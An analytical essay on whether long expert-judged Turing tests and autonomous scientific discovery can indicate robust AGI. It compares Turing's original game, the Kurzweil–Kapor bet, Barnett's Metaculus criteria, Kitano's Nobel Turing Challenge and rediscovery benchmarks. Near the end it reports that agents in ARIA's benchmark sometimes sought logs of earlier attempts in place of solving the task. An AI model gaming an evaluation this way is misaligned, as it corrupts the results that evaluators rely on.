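# Difficult Turing tests and autonomous scientific research as indicators of robust AGI

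## What the two tests are meant to indicate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the all-round mental ability that people have, rather than one built for a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Nobody can observe all-round ability directly, so people must infer it from results that would be hard to get without it. One candidate is passing a Turing test, in which a judge questions hidden contestants by text and tries to identify the machine. Another is autonomous research, in which the machine, rather than a person, chooses the scientific question, plans and runs the work, and interprets the results.

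Both tests have easy versions that show very little. A two-minute chat with a stranger online is a simple Turing test, and a program that fits a curve to a chemist's data has done a small piece of science. Serious proposals use harder versions. A difficult Turing test adds longer questioning, expert judges, judges who try to expose the machine, or hard tasks during the conversation. Research is a demanding test when the machine has to do the difficult parts without help.

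The question matters in late 2026 because machines now get results that look like passes. In five-minute games reviewed in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), judges picked OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, but an older model fooled only one judge in 37 when Temtsin and colleagues ran the game without a time limit. AI laboratories also report that their systems carry out part of the laboratories' own research. Yet people still disagree about whether AGI exists, partly because they define it differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six positions on what AGI means. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on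 levels of capability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. An economic definition needed evidence about replaced labour, and the sixth position doesn't allow yes-or-no verdicts. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally shouldn't carry much weight. Still, it seems right that more facts about the machines won't settle an argument in which the two sides are measuring different things. The definition also matters financially. Temtsin and colleagues mention the 13-billion-dollar contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which the companies came to dispute the meaning of "AGI".

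### General capability and robust AGI

General capability is competence across many kinds of intellectual task, including tasks the system wasn't prepared for. Robust AGI is general capability that holds up on unfamiliar problems, under hostile questioning and over repeated attempts. These are working definitions, as no standard ones exist.

Both tests combine breadth, level and reliability, which can occur separately. Breadth is the range of things a system can do. A parent who cooks dinner, mends a tap, fills in a tax form and advises a teenager in one day has breadth, but needn't be especially good at any of these tasks. Level is how well someone does a given task. A concert violinist and a child in the school orchestra may play the same piece at very different levels. Reliability is how often the performance succeeds. A driver who parks perfectly on Monday and dents the car behind on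 Tuesday knows how to park but doesn't do it reliably.

Published definitions of AGI mostly deal with breadth and level of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these versatility and proficiency. A well-known scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly separates generality from performance, but it divides generality into only "narrow" and "general". According to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. If they are right, passing any single test can show at most that a system has moved part of the way up this scale.

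The word "robust" adds reliability, which neither pair of terms covers. A system that solves an unfamiliar problem once in twenty tries has shown that it can solve the problem, but not that anyone could depend on it to do so.

The clause about unprepared tasks also matters, because a machine could in principle have a huge stock of rehearsed skills and be helpless at the first task outside it. A test can reveal this weakness only if it contains something new. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults the DeepMind definition for measuring what a system can already do and neglecting how well it adapts.

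*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives two reasons why "human" doesn't work as the required level in a theoretical definition. Nobody has settled which humans to use, on which tasks, with what time and resources. And humans aren't general in any strict sense, because their competence reflects the narrow range of tasks that their environment and culture have set them. Both are fair objections to using humans in a mathematical definition, which is the paper's aim, but they matter less for a practical test. People are the only example of general intelligence anyone has, as *A Definition of AGI* points out, and a Turing test at least makes the comparison concrete by putting a particular person up against the machine.

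### Turing's game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game.

The game starts with people only. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge knows them as X and Y, can ask them anything, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the judge identify them wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best plan was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman won't help much, since the man can type the same thing.

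Then a machine takes the man's place. Read literally, this might mean that the machine has to pass for a woman, and some scholars read it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends the more common reading, in which the machine poses as a human and the other contestant is a human of either sex. The judge now has to pick out the machine, and Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman.

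The game in which a man imitates a woman sets the standard for the machine. Suppose judges mix up the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100. A machine then does well if judges also mistake it for the human in about 40 games out of 100. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 edition of Turing's paper, argues that the man-imitates-woman game is therefore part of the scoring, not just a way of explaining the rules. The standard is sensible because it compares the machine with a person who is also pretending to be something he isn't.

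Typed text hides voices and also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that judges don't penalize a machine for its appearance. The judge can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. The contestant declines to write the sonnet and takes about 30 seconds to give the sum as 105621, which is 100 too low, presumably the kind of mistake a person might make. The main reason a pass might indicate breadth is that a judge can test many abilities by switching between subjects such as poetry, arithmetic and chess, but this depends on the judge actually doing so.

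In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would make the wrong identification at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. People have repeatedly used this forecast of progress by around 2000 as a pass mark. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman was announced to have passed because it fooled 33% of judges at a competition. Temtsin and colleagues call this use of the forecast a misinterpretation, and Turing's paper supports them, since it sets no time limit or number of rounds for the game itself.

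Whether a machine passes can depend on which rule is used. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) describes three rules in use: the 70% figure from the forecast, a requirement that the machine do better than chance at convincing judges it is the human, and the comparison with the man-imitates-woman game. If judges mistake a machine for the human in 35 games out of 100, and mix up the man and the woman in 40 out of 100, the machine passes by the forecast, fails by a wide margin against chance, and narrowly fails on Turing's own comparison.

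### The jury version of 1952

Turing changed the format two years later in a BBC radio discussion, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), which also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the single judge and questions one hidden contestant at a time, so its members cannot compare the answers with another contestant's. They repeat this "quite a number of times", sometimes with a machine and sometimes with a person. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not give a number.

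Proudfoot reports that Turing worried jurors would answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Including human contestants guards against this strategy, because a juror who uses it will be wrong whenever the contestant is human.

In the broadcast, Turing also let jurors ask anything and let the machine use all sorts of tricks to seem more human, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. But he said that the jurors should not be experts on machines, so a difficult Turing test with expert judges is more demanding than the one he described. He also said that it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He gave fifty years for the five-minute game, which suggests that he thought it much easier than the unrestricted one.

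### Indicators, definitions and false passes

Turing said in the same broadcast that he didn't want to give a definition of thinking. He offered something closer to an indicator, which for AGI means an observable result that people take as evidence of general capability. A definition would state what general capability is. A high temperature, for example, indicates an infection but doesn't define one. One good counterexample refutes a definition, but an indicator can remain useful if counterexamples are rare.

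A condition is sufficient for something if meeting it guarantees that thing, and necessary if the thing can't be present without it. In Copeland's example, spontaneous breathing is sufficient for being alive, but it isn't necessary, because a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking, yet be so unlike a person that it would fail the test, so passing can't be necessary for thinking. Copeland holds that passing is arguably sufficient.

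For judging real machines even "sufficient" is probably too strong, since it promises a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Turing's proposal as probabilistic: success should raise confidence in the machine's intelligence by some amount, which depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the judge and the human contestant are, and how many separate games the machine plays. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let G stand for "the system has general capability":

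$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The last fraction compares how often capable systems pass with how often incapable ones do. In an invented example, an observer initially gives a system a 10% chance of having general capability, or odds of 1 to 9. On an easy test, capable systems pass 80% of the time and incapable ones 40%. The fraction is 2, and a pass raises the observer's estimate from 10% to about 18%. On a hard test, capable systems pass 60% of the time and incapable ones 2%. The fraction is 30, and a pass raises the estimate from 10% to about 77%. A pass on the hard test is much stronger evidence, even though 40% of capable systems fail it. A failure on it is weaker evidence than a pass, lowering the estimate from 10% to about 4%.

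Most of the difference comes from the 2% rate of false passes, which are passes by systems without the capability the testers were looking for.

The five-minute Turing test can fail a highly capable machine and pass a much weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of a machine that could hold its own with specialists in medicine, law and mathematics but refuses to lie. It would fail if a judge asked whether it was a machine, because it would say yes. A chatbot with a small stock of replies could pass by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, as Eugene Goostman did, if the organisers only required it to fool 30% of judges, since judges can attribute its odd answers to the boy's age and limited English.

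Like passing a Turing test, doing autonomous research is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. Most people never make a scientific discovery, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system might also reach a publishable result by searching one corner of chemistry exhaustively, or because a person had quietly picked the promising question for it. The rate of such false positives is harder to estimate for research than for conversation. Experimenters who run Turing tests can enter ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and count how many judges it fools, but the equivalent for research is less obvious.

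## The case for long questioning by expert judges

The case for a difficult Turing test rests on the judges' freedom to ask anything. The builders have to finish the machine before the questions exist, so they can't prepare an answer to each one. If the machine still does well after hours of questions from people who know where such machines usually fail, the simplest explanation may be that it can handle most of what people can.

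### Why free questioning might reveal general capability

The idea is older than computers. The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes believed that no machine could respond sensibly to everything people might say to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would therefore have accepted Turing's test as a good test.

A little arithmetic shows why the length of the questioning matters. Suppose a machine is hopeless at 5% of the subjects a judge might raise. If the judge picks a new subject at random each time, and a hopeless answer always gives the machine away, its chance of surviving n questions is

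$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ questions}) = (1 - 0.05)^n$$

At one question a minute, the machine has a 77% chance of surviving five minutes and about a 0.2% chance of surviving two hours. Real judges are less efficient because they stay on a subject for a while. If 120 questions cover only 30 subjects, the machine survives about 21% of the time. But a hostile judge can also choose questions based on earlier answers, for example by asking more about cooking after an answer about it sounds odd.

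The calculation also assumes that the judge notices a hopeless answer, and that the human contestant wouldn't have given one just as bad. People have plenty of gaps too. An expert judge is useful mainly because she knows which mistakes machines make and people don't.

Follow-up questions make preparation harder still. A machine could answer "Why does bread rise?" with a stored paragraph about yeast, but it is much less likely to have one about dough left in the fridge for three days and then put into a cold oven. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) contrasts this kind of questioning with "static" versions of the test, in which people read finished text and guess whether a machine wrote it. Those readers can't respond with a harder question.

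In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) points out that ordinary AI benchmarks use questions fixed in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to them at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge in a free conversation can paste in a question from any written exam and then change the details. The conversation can therefore be as hard as the hardest text exam the judge knows, though a lazy judge can make it very easy.

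In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gives a more theoretical reason for breadth, arguing that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of what a person can do than to produce all of it. Many programs play chess well, but presumably far fewer designs could also comfort a grieving friend and explain how to bleed a radiator. Each extra subject therefore lowers the rate of false passes by ruling out some of the ways a machine without general capability could pass.

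The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor thought that links between subjects would be especially hard for a machine. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) allowed that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam, because that depends on recalling facts. But he doubted that it could connect things in new ways, and he expected a smart, determined judge to expose it. His main reason was that people learn about taste, touch and emotion through experience and never write most of it down, so a machine couldn't get it from books. This argument looks weaker now that language models can pass for people in five-minute chats, but five minutes is a small sample, and Kapor had a much longer interrogation in mind.

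This argument appeals even to philosophers who distrust the test. The conventional view in philosophy is that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence, yet Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, describes an overwhelming sense that only "orneriness" would lead anyone to deny intelligence to a machine that passed a full-fledged live test.

None of this applies to a conversation on a set topic. At the third contest for the Loebner Prize, eight judges from the media each held one ten-minute and one eight-minute conversation with each of eight terminals, each on a specific topic (Education Week, 1993). A programmer who knows the topic can prepare for it, but fairly unsubtle questions still easily exposed the entries of the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

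### The rules of the main proposals

Several people have turned the general idea into rules. The forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a demanding version for Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. His question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), needed precise terms so that forecasters could agree on whether it had happened. Metaculus also has a question about the first general AI system, in which a hard Turing test is one of four conditions. The prediction market Manifold reproduces its terms in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

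Kapor's version comes from a bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a machine will pass by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003), Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate specialists, proposed a contest against elite scientists. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) argues for testing a robot, not just a machine that types. Ng's "Turing-AGI Test" has the machine do a job instead of holding a conversation.

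| Proposal | Length | Judges | Tasks | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's test on Metaculus | At least two consecutive hours | Experts on current AI and how it fails | Any conversation, in any medium that allows natural language | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the human contestants |
| Metaculus's composite question, as copied by Manifold | Two hours for the conversation | People with instructions to ask difficult questions that favour humans | Conversation with text, images and audio; assembling a model car; exam questions; coding problems | One unified system meets all four conditions |
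| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours for each judge with each contestant | Three people whom a committee selects | Any typed conversation | The machine convinces two of three judges that it is human, and its median rank matches or beats that of two of three humans |
| Feigenbaum | No fixed length | A member of the US National Academies in the relevant field | Problems, explanations and theories in that field | In one field out of three, the judge can't reliably tell the machine from a colleague |
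| Harnad | A lifetime, if need be | Any people who deal with the machine | Everything people can do in the real world | Nobody can tell its performance from a person's |
| Ng | Several days | A judge who designs the work | A job done through a computer, undisclosed in advance | The machine does the job as well as a skilled human |

A two-hour test can involve different amounts of questioning. In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, each of three judges interviews each of four contestants for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. Barnett's definition requires the machine to communicate "with judges" for two consecutive hours. Read literally, this would let five judges split the time into 24 minutes each. In the 2001 paper, Harnad rejects the idea of passing in one evening, since a real pen pal can keep writing to many people for a lifetime.

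Barnett is the only one who requires judges to have expertise in AI itself. The requirement is meant to prevent systems from passing because the judges spend their time on small talk or don't know which questions current systems handle badly. The bet has no such requirement, although the committee could choose experts.

The human contestants matter almost as much as the judges. A bored volunteer who gives careless answers for two hours looks a lot like a bad chatbot, and the machine benefits each time a judge mistakes a person for a machine. Barnett therefore requires the human contestants, like the judges, to understand AI, and to make a sincere effort to show that they are human. Under Kurzweil's rules, the judges can't know the human contestants personally or by reputation, and the contestants can't use machine intelligence to enhance their own. Otherwise a person could copy another chatbot's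 replies. The human contestants and the machine may all invent a life story, so that a question about where it went to school doesn't immediately expose the machine.

The bet has two pass conditions because neither is enough alone. If all three judges were generous and called every contestant human, the machine would convince them all without doing anything impressive. So the judges must also rank the four contestants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). If the machine gets ranks of 3, 2 and 4, its median is 3, and it passes this part as long as at least two of the three people have medians of 3 or less. Barnett's rule is more lenient in one respect, because with five human contestants, a machine can pass even if half the judges correctly identify it, provided the other half mistake a person for the machine.

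The composite question adds conditions that conversation can't cover. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, which excludes systems that can only talk. It must average 90% on the exam and score at least 75% in every subject, so a high score in law can't make up for a very low one in physics. In the coding condition, only the first attempt counts. The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car, which is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs.

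Some of these conditions are less strict than they look. The exam and coding questions come from existing collections, so developers can prepare for them, which free questioning is supposed to prevent. The system must pass the conversation "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough. The question can also resolve on a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions, without anyone holding the two-hour conversation.

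Feigenbaum deliberately gave up breadth. He thought that Turing's version mostly tested how much a machine knew about human life, and that giving a computer that knowledge would take an enormous effort. He wanted instead to test the quality of reasoning that separates Einstein from everyone else. In his test, the judge poses problems as she would to a colleague, and the organisers can restrict the conversation to the field's jargon so that ordinary language doesn't matter.

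This makes his test demanding but a poor indicator of general capability, because a machine can win in astrophysics and know nothing about anything else. Feigenbaum's own paper illustrates this. He could see both the mathematics department and the medical school from his office at Stanford, and in a medical emergency he would want his colleagues to rush him to the doctors, however powerfully the mathematicians could reason. Harnad instead objects to the Einstein standard because nearly every human would fail it too.

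Harnad adds the condition that the machine must have a body. People recognise, handle and describe objects as well as writing about them, and he doubts that words can mean anything to a system that has only ever connected them to other words. In the 2001 paper he imagines sending a pen pal a photograph and asking about the blue object in it, or enclosing the object itself. A computer with no senses couldn't answer. Many current models accept photographs, so that part of the example is out of date, but they still can't examine an enclosed object. Harnad also thought it very unlikely that a machine without a robot's abilities could keep passing the written version of the test over a lifetime of letters. The success of chatbots in short games is only weak evidence against this, since those games test a much shorter exchange.

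Ng's test would exclude a system that knows a great deal but can't learn a new job. In his example, the machine trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and gets feedback. This is a good test of whether it can learn and keep working for days, which two hours of chat would mostly miss. But a single job is a narrow sample. Ng says that a reasonable definition of AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and answering phones as well as a skilled operator doesn't show that a machine can do conveyancing or teach algebra. The judge would have to set many different jobs before a pass was strong evidence that the machine could do a wide range of work.

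### Hiding and performing

In most of these tests, the machine passes only if judges can't tell it from a person, so being too good can be as damaging as being too bad. Ng's test only requires the machine to perform well. A February 2024 blog post that proposed a "Strong Turing Test" takes the same approach to conversation, rewarding the better answer instead of the more human one. The composite question combines the two approaches, since its conversation requires the machine to pass as human but its other three conditions don't.

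Suppose a judge asks a machine to translate "Shut the gate or the goat will get into the beans again" into Finnish, Swahili, Korean and Welsh, which a capable machine can do in seconds. If it only has to show its ability, it should give all four translations, and a judge who has them checked will learn something about its command of languages. If it has to pass as human, the translations will probably give it away, because hardly anyone knows all four languages. Its best reply is then something like "No chance, I did two years of school French". A program that couldn't translate a word might give the same reply, as might a person, so the judge learns almost nothing about the machine's ability to translate.

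The judge could then ask, in English, why a goat in the beans is worse than a goat in the barn. Any adult can answer that, so the machine has no reason to hold back, and a silly answer counts against it in either kind of test. The two kinds of test differ mainly where machines are better than people. The composite question therefore has good reason to instruct judges to favour the human contestants, since this leads them to test things that people can do and machines might not be able to.

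Feigenbaum expected a superhuman computer to be easy to tell from an elite scientist, because it would offer sound theories that no human had reached. It would therefore fail his test, while a computer that was only as good as the scientist would pass.

Requiring a machine to hide that it is a machine also rewards skills that have little to do with general capability. Ng says that entrants in the Loebner competition needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* reports that models did much worse without a persona prompt, which tells them what human character to play. The prompt changes how a model presents itself, but presumably doesn't make it much more capable. Harnad would object that his test has nothing to do with tricks, since a winner must really be able to do whatever a person can do, for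 life. But the winner would still have to hide any knowledge that might give it away, such as its Welsh.

This may partly explain why, as Pantsar (2025) notes in *Intelligence is not deception*, reports of programs passing the Turing test have had relatively little effect.

Testing whether a machine can pass as human does have one advantage, because nobody needs a marking scheme. Feigenbaum liked Turing's test because it relies on standards that a human judge can apply without spelling them out. A judge who only has to say which contestant is human can ask about grief, jokes or the best way to apologise to a neighbour. In a test of performance, someone has to decide which apology is better, and reasonable people will disagree. I expect performance to be the better measure of general capability where we can check the answer, and comparison with a hidden human to be most useful for everything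 else.

### Whether anyone has run a full-length test

No full-length version of these tests appears to have taken place by May 2026. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year a machine will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, was still open then. It refers traders to Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet for suitable criteria. The San Diego experiment used five-minute games, well short of two hours, as a comment on the market notes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, no reported test has met even the conditions Turing himself specified.

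Cost is one likely reason. A session under the rules of the bet has at least three trials, totaling at least 72 hours of interviews, and any committee member who calls for a session before the final one has to find the money for it. Barnett's version needs experts as both judges and contestants, while a five-minute game needs only volunteers and a chat window.

The bet has $20,000 at stake, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil didn't claim victory when Eugene Goostman made the news that year, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. A laboratory can't settle the bet with its own test. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, has to arrange the test that counts, according to a clarification on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*.

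In October 2025, forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020). The median forecast for when an AI would pass Barnett's own test was May 2029. The bet's rules provide for a final session in 2029, so at least one full-length test should take place even if nobody pays for an earlier one.

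## The case for unaided scientific discovery

Research produces claims about the world that other people can check regardless of who made them, whereas even two hours of expert questioning in a Turing test produces an opinion about how human the contestant seemed. Research also tests a machine's ability without rewarding it for disguising that ability, since the machine has no reason to hide that it knows Welsh or pretend to be slow at arithmetic in order to seem human.

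### What research demands

Suppose the tomatoes at one end of a greenhouse keep splitting. To explain why, a grower first has to notice the problem and decide that it deserves a month's work. She then has to think of possible causes, such as uneven watering or cold air from the door, and design an experiment that separates them, perhaps by swapping some plants between the two ends. If the result contradicts the explanation she favours, she has to work out whether the explanation or the experiment was wrong. Finally, she has to describe what she found clearly enough for other growers to use it.

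Research requires choosing a problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, revising after failure and explaining the result. Models now do very well on exam questions, but these mostly leave out choosing the problem. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, but the physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models lack the "scientific taste" to pick a question worth asking. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can run research from start to finish. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants tests of whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and ask non-obvious questions.

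These abilities also have to work together. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* describes a study of 57 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. The agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects only 1% of the time. If a project consisted of n independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of finishing would be

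$$P(\text{finish}) = 0.7^n$$

which falls to 1% at about 13 steps. To finish such a project half the time, an agent would need to succeed at about 95% of the steps. Real agents can go back and repair a step, and the article dates from October 2025, so newer ones presumably do better. But the calculation shows why a whole project tests reliability much more severely than its parts do.

The strongest argument for research as a test is that a machine can predict something nobody has observed yet, so people can check an answer that couldn't have been in its training data. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, to distinguish explaining a known result from predicting a new one. The theory accounted for an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds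 a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which astronomers had known about for decades. It also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount, which astronomers checked during an eclipse in 1919.

An experiment can't show whether a person supplied the crucial idea, though, and sometimes nobody can do the experiment. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (IO+, *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible*, 2026). The preprint reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, but no experimental evidence favours one theory of quantum gravity over another, as Science 2.0 points out. For now, physicists have to rely on each other's opinions of the work, which were mixed. One critic called it a "publicity stunt".

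### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) calls for AI systems that can carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony AI, first proposed the challenge in 2016. He uses the prize only as a symbol of the level he has in mind, and the science prizes are currently open only to living people, organisations and institutions. He also wants a continuous flow of discoveries rather than a single lucky one.

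The challenge has two goals. One is a machine that does highly autonomous research and makes discoveries at scale. The other is a machine that chooses its topics strategically and can explain a discovery's value, methods, reasoning, applications and social implications.

Kitano judges a system's autonomy by how much people decide in advance. The robot scientists Adam and Eve, which ran experiments in yeast genetics and drug screening, were in his view automated but not autonomous, because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. A semi-autonomous system might be told to find a way of turning one type of cell into another, and then choose which chemicals and procedures to try. A more autonomous one would also decide what to investigate next. Kitano doubts that complete autonomy is possible, since the owner's intentions will always influence the work. Anyone judging a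 pass therefore needs to see the instructions, because "cure cancer" leaves far more for the machine to work out than a list of 40 compounds to test.

Feigenbaum's contest tests whether a machine is indistinguishable from a top scientist. Kitano separates this from making a great discovery, and leaves open whether a machine that made such a discovery would also pass the contest. He imagines a developer giving such a machine an invented identity, much as Bitcoin's inventor published as Satoshi Nakamoto and remained unknown. He would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about who its candidates were and whether they were human.

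But he expects a machine's best method to be very different from a scientist's. People pick the few hypotheses that seem most likely to matter, whereas a machine could generate and test enormous numbers of them, including dull ones, because a series of minor findings sometimes leads to a major one. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than the version that had studied them. A machine like this might make a great discovery but be poor at conversation with a laureate, and a machine that discusses other people's discoveries brilliantly might never make one.

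A discovery is weaker evidence of general capability if it comes from exhaustive search. If a machine tests 10,000 hypotheses and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to something important, it has about an 86% chance of at least one success, even if it can't tell which ones are promising. This wouldn't be a problem for Kitano, who wants discoveries rather than proof of general intelligence. His second goal is a better indicator of robust AGI, because choosing a topic well and explaining its importance require a much broader understanding. According to Scientific American, people at the challenge's meetings still discuss whether an AI scientist would need to be an AGI.

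Failing a Nobel-level test shows little, because nearly everyone would fail it too, and it could be a long time before an AI passes. Ross King, one of the organisers, thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough to pass, but says it could take 10 years or 50.

### Making old discoveries again

Testers can check whether an AI system reaches a known finding from information that doesn't contain it, so they don't have to wait for a new discovery. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024) proposes seven such tests. Each uses a discovery that was important in the history of science and that a system can make on a computer from a self-contained source of data.

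| Discovery | What the system gets | What it must find |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-centred planetary system | Positions of objects in the night sky at any time | Kepler's three laws, and that the planets orbit the Sun |
| Laws of motion | Control of objects in the video game Minecraft | The law of inertia, and how objects accelerate under gravity |
| Vibrating strings | Positions of points on simulated strings | The equation for their motion, with no prior calculus |
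| Maxwell's equations | A simulator of electricity and magnetism | The equations or equivalent ones, with no prior calculus |
| Initial value problems | Software for algebra and numerical calculation | A method of solving them at least as accurate as fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a standard technique |
| Huffman coding | A large body of text, and functions for handling bits | The code that stores the text in the least space, with a fixed string of bits for each character |
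| Sorting | Many examples of sorting lists of whole numbers | A method whose expected running time grows in proportion to n log n for n numbers |

In the planetary test, the system can query AstroPy, a software library for astronomy, for the position of any observable object at any moment. In Yin's example, the library returns the angles for the object's height above the horizon and its compass direction. The system can also use programs that fit formulas to data and simplify the formulas. Yin withholds human writing, along with any dataset that contains clues, because too many documents state that the Earth orbits the Sun for anyone to remove that fact from a general collection.

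To succeed, the system must conclude that the planets orbit the Sun and find Kepler's laws. These are that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that

$$T^2 \propto a^3$$

where T is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit and a is half the long axis of its ellipse. This is difficult because the data show the sky from a planet that is itself spinning and moving. Mars, for example, sometimes appears to go backwards as the Earth overtakes it.

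The system gets only a bonus for working out that the Earth orbits the Sun. It could pass by reaching a refined version of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe's model, in which the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. But Yin says that a scientist needs to be able to make bold conjectures, such as that the Earth resembles the planets, so I would make the bonus question compulsory.

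The tools can also give away the answer. AstroPy can convert positions to sun-centred coordinates, so a system could try each option and notice that one makes the planets' paths much simpler. The motion test has a different problem, because Minecraft doesn't always follow real physics. Yin's sample program places a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later. Stone blocks don't fall in Minecraft, so a system that accurately reported the result would be wrong about real gravity.

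Yin claims only that passing most of the seven tests would show that AI research was heading in the right direction. That seems about right, because the tester has already chosen the problem and supplied the relevant data. A pass would mainly show that the system could form hypotheses and express them mathematically. The ban on human writing also excludes ordinary language models, which are the systems most people want to test.

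Two other projects try to include them. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) removes the technical vocabulary from famous discoveries and presents them as puzzles, though a model might still recognise them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) uses invented worlds with hidden rules that can't be found in any textbook. ARIA found that agents sometimes looked for the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules. On one of its two benchmarks, it runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs would then be credited with success in about 66% of worlds, so this score is a poor guide to reliability.

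### General relativity from the physics of 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test based on a more famous discovery, general relativity. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive the theory independently, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

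This test lets the system learn from human writing if it is old enough. It also demands more imagination than finding Kepler's laws in unlimited data. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues that Einstein had very little data to guide him. Newton's theory worked extremely well, and astronomers had explained the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by proposing an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would probably have added a planet too. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy thinks the hard part was inventing general relativity's basic assumptions, and he accepts that a language model could probably derive the theory from those assumptions.

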